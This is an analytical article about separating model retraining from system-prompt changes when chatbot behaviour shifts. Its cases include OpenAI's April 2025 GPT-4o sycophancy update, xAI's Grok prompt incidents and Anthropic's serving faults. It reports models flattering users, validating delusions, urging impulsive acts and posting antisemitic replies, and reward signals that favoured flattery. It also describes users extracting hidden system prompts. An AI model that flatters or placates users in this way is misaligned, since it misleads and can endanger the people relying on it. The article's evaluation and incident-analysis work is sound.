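A small interaction can also result from the choice of scale. The odds of flattery are the number of flattering answers divided by the number of other answers. The new prompt multiplies these odds by about 1.4 with both models, from 0.25 to 0.35 with the old one and from 0.79 to 1.08 with the new one, so the interaction practically disappears on this scale.

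In a similar test in April 2026, Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time, a method known as ablation. The line limiting answer length lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by the same amount, so there was no sign that its effect depended on the model. But Anthropic also wrote that the line had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the whole prompt as one block can't reveal such interactions, and testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changed lines can make 1,024 different prompts.

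The crossed test is especially useful when a prompt hides a change in the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a habit of mentioning goblins, and in April 2026 the researcher Ethan Mollick pointed out a line about this in the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post. If the line worked, comparing Codex before and after the update would have shown little change, but running both models without the line would have exposed the habit. xAI also used a prompt this way in July 2025. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompt first and said a fix to the model was coming.

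### When one of the four cells is missing

The old model with the new prompt is the combination most likely to be missing, because the company may withdraw the old model before anyone thinks of testing it that way. A tester who saved answers from the old product still has 20% for the old model with the old prompt, 44% for the new model with the old prompt, and 52% for the new model with the new prompt. The tester can still measure the 24 points from the model, but the other 8 could come from the new prompt alone or from its combination with the new model.

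If the missing cell is the new model with the old prompt, the tester can attribute 6 points to the prompt but cannot divide the remaining 26. Suppose instead that the three known rates were 20% for the old model with either prompt and 52% for the new model with the new prompt. The new model might also flatter only 20% of the time under the old prompt. Blaming retraining for the whole rise would then be a mistake, because editing the prompt would be enough to fix the problem.

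Without a result for the old model under the old prompt, the tester doesn't know how large the rise was. Assuming no interaction between model and prompt gives an estimate of 26 + 44 − 52 = 18%, instead of the true 20%. If the missing result is for the new model under the new prompt, the same assumption gives 50% instead of 52%. Both estimates are close only because the interaction is small here, and the tester can't check that without testing all four combinations.

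If the old model is no longer available and none of its answers were saved, the tester has only the new model's two results, 44% and 52%. From these the tester can measure the prompt's effect on the new model, but not the effect of retraining.

### Published and extracted system prompts

Outsiders can run the crossed test only if they have both prompts. In May 2025, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, Anthropic and xAI were two of the only major AI companies that published their prompts. A published prompt is the best available evidence, but the model may have received different text. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 appeared nowhere in the company's published prompt history. xAI was updating its public collection by hand, and he recommended that it publish new prompts automatically.

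For other products, testers depend on users who get a chatbot to repeat its instructions. *System Prompts Leaks* collects the results, including prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. The collection is on GitHub, which records the date of every revision, so it can show that a prompt was in use by a certain day, though the company may have introduced it much earlier.

An extracted prompt is text that the model generated, so the model may have shortened, paraphrased or invented parts of it, or copied the text from somewhere else. When a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Grok 4 Heavy had also seemed to block requests for its prompt, but a display fault may have hidden any text containing certain formatting tags.

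A tester can make an extracted prompt more credible by extracting it repeatedly in fresh chats, from different accounts and with search turned off. Invented passages are unlikely to match word for word each time, although a model could also recite an old prompt it saw in training. Trying the same method on Claude, whose real prompt is largely public, gives an idea of how many errors to expect. Chauvin and colleagues mention that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt from log probabilities if an API returns them, but consumer apps don't.

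The most useful check is to run the right snapshot through the API with the extracted prompt and compare its answers with the app's. If the app flatters 52% of the time and the API does so about as often, the prompt is probably good enough for the crossed test. If the API's rate is only 35%, either the prompt is wrong or another part of the product, such as memory or routing, is affecting the answers.

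Readers can compare two accurate copies of a system prompt and still attribute a change in behavior to the wrong line. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, picked out an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later said this instruction had not caused the model's flattery that April. A difference between two prompts is only a possible cause until someone runs the model with and without it.

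### Grok on X in 2025

xAI blamed altered instructions for three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In February, Grok stopped using sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok's system prompt was open to users, and several of them found an instruction to ignore such sources. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone, and said that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nobody needed a statistical test, because the instruction described the behavior almost exactly.

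In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, including business software. xAI said in a statement, printed in full by VentureBeat, that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. A single topic that suddenly appears in every conversation is a strong sign of a changed prompt. But xAI did not reveal the exact wording, so outsiders could not reproduce the effect or tell how far it extended. Around the same time, Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

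The July incident shows how the public evidence can mislead. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Many people looked for the cause in the latest known change to its prompt, which was made on July 6 and included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quoted that instruction. xAI later attributed the behavior to a different change, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other software had added outdated instructions to the bot's input, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI used ablation to trace the behavior to three passages, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to fear offending people who are "politically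 correct".

At least one of the passages xAI blamed was missing from the public record, so a crossed test using the published prompts would have tested the wrong text. xAI's account is specific and plausible, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust for the same reason.

Comparing snapshots would not have found the cause of any of the three incidents. In July, xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, as BOOM reported, and that its other services were unaffected. Hourly checks on xAI's API would also have missed the fault. Outsiders needed saved replies from X and the exact instructions the bot had received to find the cause.

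### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Someone comparing snapshots during Anthropic's infrastructure problems of August and September 2025 could have wrongly accused the company of retraining a model. Running Sonnet 4 on several platforms would have been a better test. Anthropic reported that misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The fault that inserted foreign characters didn't affect either platform. If the same snapshot works well on Amazon Bedrock and badly on Anthropic's own service, the weights are very unlikely to be the cause.

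Even this test could have missed the fault if run at the wrong time. Anthropic did not publish rates of bad answers, so suppose a correctly routed request produces one 10% of the time and a misrouted request 40% of the time. With 16% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises to 14.8%, and a tester would need about 740 requests on each platform for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In early August, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have been 10.24%, and the tester would have needed about 250,000 requests on each platform.

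The average also hides how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Testers should open many separate conversations and check whether the bad answers cluster in a few of them. Such clustering suggests a routing fault, because retraining would affect every conversation.

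Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If Claude makes a syntax error and then corrects it, the program may still run, and a test that scores only the final result records a success. Counting stray characters or corrected errors would probably have been more sensitive.

No outside test could have identified the compiler bug. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where the company undid the change as a precaution. Outsiders could at most have shown that something was wrong with how Anthropic served the model.

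Testers can check afterwards whether they collected their data during a known fault. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that dates the main Sonnet 4 problem to August 5 through September 4 and mentions an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Testers need to repeat any tests from those periods before attributing a change in behavior to the weights.

### From a change in weights to its cause in training

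In the invented example, many kinds of training could explain the 24-point increase in flattery that came with the new weights. The company might have started rewarding answers that users like, added warmer example answers, or weakened a penalty for inaccurate praise. The model's answers alone would not show which.

The cause of a change in behavior may not resemble the behavior. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit partly to training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. A reward signal for that personality had scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI said can happen when a company reuses a model's answers as training data.

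An outsider comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 could have found the increase in mentions of goblins. Turning off the Nerdy personality would have seemed to rule it out as the cause, because the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI removed the reward for them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but Gizmodo reported that GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. A tester who saw goblins in GPT-5.5 might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that OpenAI was still rewarding them.

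Properly isolating the effect of a reward requires training the model with and without that reward while keeping everything else the same, much as xAI and Anthropic tested a prompt with and without certain lines. Outsiders can delete a line from a prompt and rerun the questions for a few dollars, but they cannot retrain GPT-5.1 without one of its rewards because they have neither its weights nor its training data.

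## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, edited the system prompt and then restored the earlier model, within about five days. The new model flattered people so heavily that examples spread across social media over a weekend. Several well-informed observers blamed a line in the system prompt. OpenAI later attributed the behavior to training, but outsiders have never been able to check this.

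### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI gave the dates on May 2, in the longer of its two accounts. It began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems.

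ChatGPT therefore went through several combinations of model and prompt in less than a week:

| 2025 | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 24 | Earlier version | Original |
| April 24 to 25 | Earlier version for some users, update for others | Original |
| April 25 to 27 | Update | Original |
| Night of April 27 | Update | Revised |
| April 28 to 29 | Update for some users, earlier version for others | Revised |
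| From April 29 | Earlier version | Probably still revised |

The prompt column is partly inferred, because OpenAI did not say in its account whether it also changed the prompt at launch or how long it kept the revised one.

OpenAI's release notes for April 25 gave little warning of the sycophancy. They mentioned better problem solving in science and mathematics, changes to when GPT-4o saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Later lists of product changes can omit the update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, includes a dated list that has the April 29 rollback but not the April 25 update, so anyone who matched complaints to that list would miss the update that made the rollback necessary.

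It is less clear when the flattery began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on April 25 that the model "glazes too much" (flatters excessively), according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025). Two days later he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hits rewind on a ChatGPT feature after users notice strange behavior*. The update before April's was on March 27. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The April update probably worsened an existing tendency, in which case the model OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic.

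### What users saw

A Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick. The model called the plan "genius" and, according to the title of the user's post, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted the reply at length and noted that the user had also published the prompt, so this is one of the few examples that someone could test on another version.

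In a more worrying example, PC Gamer, citing The Verge, described a user who told the model that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The model reportedly answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

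Screenshots like these show that the model could behave badly, but not how often it did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million got an absurd answer each week, that would be 500 people, and people share the most absurd answers. Reports from routine use are less dramatic but give a better idea of how widespread the behavior was. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on outlines for her own work and finding that the model increasingly called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer".

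### The line about the user's vibe

The first public diagnosis came from comparing system prompts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt both before and after the Sunday night fix, and Willison compared the two versions. The older one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the newer one, OpenAI had replaced that passage with a request to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

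Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, seemed to support this explanation. When he announced the first fix, he wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". On April 30, Willison wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but that he had decided to believe it because the company had not denied it.

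Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause and that the prompt change was a temporary measure while the company restored the old model. Other observers had reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The source for OpenAI's confirmation is Willison's report, because OpenAI's May 2 account describes the prompt change as a quick way to reduce the harm but does not mention the phrase.

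#### How two fixes became one

The observers' mistake was understandable, because they were comparing the right texts and had a statement from an employee. The prompt change and the rollback came about a day apart. Someone who used ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Wednesday would have noticed an improvement and found that the prompt had changed, but would have had no sign that the model had changed too. Press reports made the order less clear. Goldman wrote that Pliny's second prompt dated from after the rollback, whereas Willison linked it to the first fix, which went out before the rollback began.

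Even if the flattery had decreased on Monday morning, before OpenAI had restored the old model for many users, that would not have shown that the old prompt caused it. An instruction to avoid flattery could also restrain a model that had learned to flatter in training.

The edit also combined two changes, removing the "vibe" line and adding a direct warning against flattery. Only testing each change separately on the updated model would have shown which one helped.

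If the line had been in the prompt for months, it can't by itself explain why the behavior changed in April. It might still have contributed, because a newly trained model may follow an old instruction more closely than its predecessor did. OpenAI's denial is a good reason to reject the line as the main cause, but removing the line may still have had an effect.

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, gave another reason to doubt that the system prompt caused the sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she told Reddit users that system prompts can influence tone but are too blunt to control subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI restored the old model the day after it edited the prompt, which suggests that it did not think the edit was enough.

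#### A test that was possible that weekend

Outsiders could perhaps have settled much of this. OpenAI offered developers the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. If it still pointed to the March model, a tester could have given that model the extracted "vibe" prompt and compared its answers with those of the ChatGPT app.

Suppose the app had flattered in 50 of 100 fresh chats with memory off, and the March model, given the same prompt, had flattered in 20 of 100. The unpaired test gives a z of 4.4, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Because the prompt was the same on both sides, the gap would have pointed to the new model or another part of the product. If both had flattered equally often, the prompt explanation would have been more plausible. The tester could then have repeated the comparison on Monday with the revised prompt, which would have completed most of a crossed test of model and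 prompt.

There is no published record of anyone doing this. A tester would have had to type a hundred messages into the app by hand, without knowing that OpenAI was about to withdraw the model. The comparison also depended on which version of the model the alias was serving.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first account on April 29. It wrote that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Willison called this account "relatively thin". In it, OpenAI said that it trains its models partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did not explain how the April update differed from earlier ones.

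In its May 2 account, OpenAI listed several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Among other changes, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for high ratings probably made it more sycophantic.

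An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals each give the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weights | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
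|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Primary 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training still favors honesty when either new signal is added alone, but it favors flattery when both are added, so a company that had tested each signal separately would not have seen the reversal. OpenAI's actual combination was different, since OpenAI named only one new reward signal and some of its other changes involved data or memory.

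The two accounts leave it unclear what was new about the use of ratings in the April update. The first describes training on ratings as normal practice, while the second calls the April signal "additional". Willison was surprised that the ratings had apparently not influenced the model in this way before, because OpenAI had been collecting them for years. The company may have used them earlier in another form or given them less weight.

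OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. For example, a chatbot that remembers that a user believes they are a prophet could agree with that belief in later conversations. Testing the updated model with memory on and off would have shown how much memory mattered, but this was possible only while the model was available.

Much of the press coverage dropped these hedges. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that the problem seemed to come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but OpenAI presented them as one contributor among several.

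OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company's own decisions. But OpenAI wrote it within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. It includes no sycophancy scores for the old and new models, and no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the rating signal, so outsiders can only judge whether the explanation fits what users saw.

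### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to a model. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Its safety tests focused on deliberate misuse, whereas here ordinary users were getting bad answers to sincere questions.

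The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how people used the product. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI used similar information to train and judge the model. It rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that got thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test. A flattering model should do well on such a test, and adding more users would only make the favorable result more certain.

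An A/B test can also miss rare but serious failures. Suppose 10,000 people took part, and the model endorsed a dangerous delusion for one user in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that no participant would encounter this, and even if one or two did, their ratings would hardly change the average. Among 500 million weekly users, it would happen to 50,000.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before release. Some of them thought this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, states that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", but this isn't in OpenAI's account. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over a few subjective warnings, which it later called the wrong decision.

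OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the A/B results were good. In June 2025, according to its release notes, it rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In April, the company had decided to roll back GPT-4o only after a weekend of public complaints and internal signals.

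### Which GPT-4o versions outsiders could call

In April 2025, developers could pin GPT-4o snapshots from May, August and November 2024. The alias gpt-4o pointed to the August snapshot, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. None of these snapshots was the model in ChatGPT just before the April update, so comparing them could not have isolated the change.

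The closest thing to a dated version of the ChatGPT model was the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. On March 27, OpenAI announced that its newest ChatGPT model was available under this alias and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, was frustrated that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI's developer page for the alias, *chatgpt-4o-latest*, lists only the alias under "snapshots", so developers had no dated name to pin.

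Reports conflict on whether the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest ever served the withdrawn model. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on April 25 that the update was available in ChatGPT but not yet through the API. The Decoder wrote at the time that the alias "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model".

Neowin's version seems more likely because it is specifically about this update, while The Decoder may have been repeating the general rule for the alias. OpenAI's release note for March mentions the API, and its note for April 25 does not. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers, provides another small clue. In the autumn of 2025, it still listed the model as chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326, with 40,052 votes. LMArena would probably have added a separate entry if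 it had noticed a new model under the alias in April. But the label is LMArena's own, and the alias could have changed for a few days without anyone there noticing.

Hourly log probability checks on the alias that week might have answered the question, but nobody can reconstruct the answer now without readings from those days. OpenAI removed the alias on February 17, 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

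#### Saved answers

As far as the public record shows, the withdrawn model's surviving answers are mostly in screenshots and in conversations users still have in their accounts. Nobody appears to have published a systematic set of them.

Old conversations could still have provided a rough paired comparison between the withdrawn model and its replacement. Someone could have asked volunteers for every chat from April 26 and 27 in which they had wanted an opinion, removed the names, sent the same messages to chatgpt-4o-latest after the rollback, and scored both sets of answers together. Using every such chat would have avoided the bias toward absurd examples, although memory and the revised prompt would still have differed between the two sets. The comparison became impossible when OpenAI removed the alias.

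### Measurements before and after

Outsiders built tests for sycophancy during and after the incident. Thacker (2025) presented one in *Introducing the Glazing Score* on April 30, prompted by reports that ChatGPT was telling people they were prophets or gods. By then OpenAI had restored the old model, so anyone who adopted the test could no longer run it on the faulty version.

*Syco-bench*, by the developer Tim Duffy, has a particularly useful design. It runs each model with and without the system prompt from the company's web interface, which helps to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. It contains four tests:

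- whether the model sides with the user over a friend in an argument
- whether its position moves toward the user's
- whether it prefers an idea when the user claims it as their own
- whether it plays along with delusional statements

Models that did badly on one test did not reliably do badly on the others. A model might, for example, refuse to take the user's side against a friend but still praise every business plan. Duffy suggests that the tests may measure different kinds of sycophancy, or that some may not measure it well. Either way, OpenAI could have added one sycophancy test before the April launch and still missed the problem.

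Steven Adler, who had led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, raised the same doubt. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (May 8, 2025), he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them and whether the rollback had solved the problem, then tested ChatGPT himself. The article's subtitle, reproduced in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, describes the results as "extremely weird" and adds that "we're a long way from making AI behave". He tested the restored model, more than a week after the rollback, so his results cannot show how much worse the withdrawn one had been.

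Adler had also warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious. Tests that look for gushing language could miss what remains. After the Sunday night fix, ChatGPT might have stopped calling plans "genius" but still failed to mention that a budget didn't add up. Planting faults in the work, as described earlier, catches that kind of failure.

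#### Studies of other GPT-4o versions

Two academic studies measured sycophancy in versions of GPT-4o from before the incident. *SycEval* used the May 2024 snapshot and tested whether models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions when the user objected. GPT-4o gave in to the user in 56.71% of cases, compared with 62.47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures include many cases where the user was right. Across the three models in the study, giving in led to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. Only the changes to a wrong answer are clearly harmful.

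The other study introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests how models respond to requests for personal advice. The researchers gave eight models open-ended questions and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They looked for five behaviors, including validating feelings without criticism, telling people they were morally right when they were not, and accepting a doubtful premise. GPT-4o had some of the highest rates. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that they had used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024 (*After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*).

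The ELEPHANT results, which appeared shortly after the rollback, show that GPT-4o was already among the more sycophantic models months earlier. This fits Altman's remark about the last couple of updates and suggests that returning to an earlier version did not make ChatGPT especially frank. Readers could easily mistake the results for a measurement of the April problem because of their timing.

Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main model of its successor, GPT-5 (64% lower), and 4 for the GPT-5 reasoning model (72% lower). But the page is an indirect source, and it labels the GPT-4o model only "GPT-4o (baseline)", without a snapshot date. Later tests with ELEPHANT still found substantial sycophancy in GPT-5 when users asked for personal advice.

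SycEval's 56.71% and Wizwand's 14.5 measure different things on different questions, so the smaller second number is not evidence that GPT-4o became less sycophantic between the two tests. Measuring the April change would have required asking the March, April and restored models the same questions, which none of these studies did.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models through the API in the summer of 2025. It warned that many of its findings would not carry over to the ChatGPT app.

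### The rollback as evidence

Researchers who can't compare two groups sometimes make a change, observe the result and then reverse the change. If a behavior appears with the change and disappears when the change is reversed, coincidence is a less likely explanation, because any other cause would have had to start and stop at the same times. OpenAI did this by accident when it updated GPT-4o and then reversed the update.

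The evidence that the April update caused the extra flattery is strong, though most of it comes from OpenAI. Complaints multiplied within days of the rollout, and the company concluded from its own data that the new model was more sycophantic. It later described the restored version as more balanced. Other changes from those days are poor explanations. For example, OpenAI added shopping features to ChatGPT's search on April 28, too late to have caused the flattery of the previous weekend.

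The reversal was a flawed experiment, though. OpenAI changed the prompt before restoring the earlier model, so some of the improvement may have come from the prompt. If the revised prompt stayed in use, ChatGPT did not fully return to its state before April 24. Complaints are also a poor measure of how often a model flatters. They would have risen as the story spread, even if the model did not change further, and fallen once OpenAI announced a fix. A tester with weekly results from the same questions could have checked for this, but no such results seem to exist.

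The reversal also doesn't show which part of the update caused the flattery. OpenAI removed the new rating signal, the memory changes and the fresher data at the same time, so flattery would have fallen whether one of them was responsible or, as OpenAI suspects, only the combination had a noticeable effect. Only OpenAI could distinguish these possibilities, by retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

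## What is lost when a version is retired

Outsiders can compare two versions only while both are still available. The provider eventually announces that it will withdraw a version (*deprecation*) and sets the date when outsiders will lose access to it (*retirement*, or "shutdown" in OpenAI's terms). Testers can still query the version until that date.

### How much notice companies give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice, and any model sooner if safety or compliance requires it. But it gave only three months' notice for the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, announcing on October 14, 2026 that it would shut them down on January 14, 2027. Its deprecations page doesn't explain the shorter notice, and someone complained of a shutdown "without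 required notice" in the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. On September 30, 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. For each active model, it also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model.

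Google lists the earliest possible shutdown date for each model and promises advance notice of the exact date, but doesn't say how much. In June 2026, it listed October 16 for gemini-2.5-pro. By mid-November, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google had moved the date to December 1 and planned to send requests for the old name to a newer model from then on. A tester may not notice the switch, as with the stable names that Google redirected earlier, whereas a request to a retired Claude model fails.

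A cloud company that hosts a model may set its own retirement date for it. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud do this for Claude models, while Microsoft Foundry follows Anthropic's dates. OpenAI's models may also have different dates on Microsoft's Azure, which a developer asked about on OpenAI's forum in November 2026. A tester who has missed a retirement date should therefore check whether another host still offers the version and, if so, run the newer version on that host too.

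A version can close to new users long before it closes to existing ones. OpenAI closed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to new users in January 2024, more than two years before it shut the model down. Google blocks new access to its models on Google Cloud one month before retiring them.

### When outsiders lost each version

| Version | Released or dated | Notice | End of access |
|---|---|---|---|
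| gpt-4-0314 | March 14, 2023 | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 13, 2023 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 13, 2024 | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Alias, no fixed version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 13, 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | August 6, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
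| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 20, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

These dates come from OpenAI's pages. The two in October 2026 are scheduled shutdown dates, and by November 18 OpenAI no longer listed either model among its upcoming shutdowns.

A comparison between two versions can't be repeated once either one is retired. One study compared the March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its GPT-3.5 comparison became unrepeatable on September 13, 2024, when OpenAI shut down both versions. Its GPT-4 comparison became unrepeatable after March 26, 2026, when the March version was shut down, although the June version remained available for another seven months.

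Users of the ChatGPT app had only 15 days' notice before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in custom GPTs until April 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old GPT-4o conversations remain, but a newer model now answers any follow-up questions, and its answers appear below GPT-4o's in the same chat.

Official shutdown lists can be wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the voice snapshot gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as having shut down on July 23, but in November it listed the same snapshot as due to shut down on January 6, 2027. The surest way to find out whether a version still works is to send it a test request.

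### What outsiders can no longer test

The most obvious loss is the chance to repeat a study that used the version. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 medical papers. In 41.6% of these, the provider had retired the model when the paper was published or was due to retire it within two years. About a third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were published after Anthropic had retired it.

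The share is probably above half by now. Wolfrath and colleagues treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which account for about 1,400 of the uses, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one. If slightly more than half of those papers came out after mid-January 2025, the share passes 50%. That is likely, because 72% of all the uses in the study date from 2025 or later. The researchers also used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts, so nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly after January 14, 2027.

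If the model used in a study has been retired and a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original study was mistaken or the models differ. Retirement doesn't make the original finding false, and a doctor may care more about whether it holds for current models.

Even open-weight models can disappear from a commercial host. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open-weight models through one company, which withdrew four within ten weeks. Another model, from DeepSeek, had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that his own program had stopped waiting too soon, but by then the host had retired the model, so he could not check. Someone with enough hardware could still run the published weights, but could not reproduce the original host's delays.

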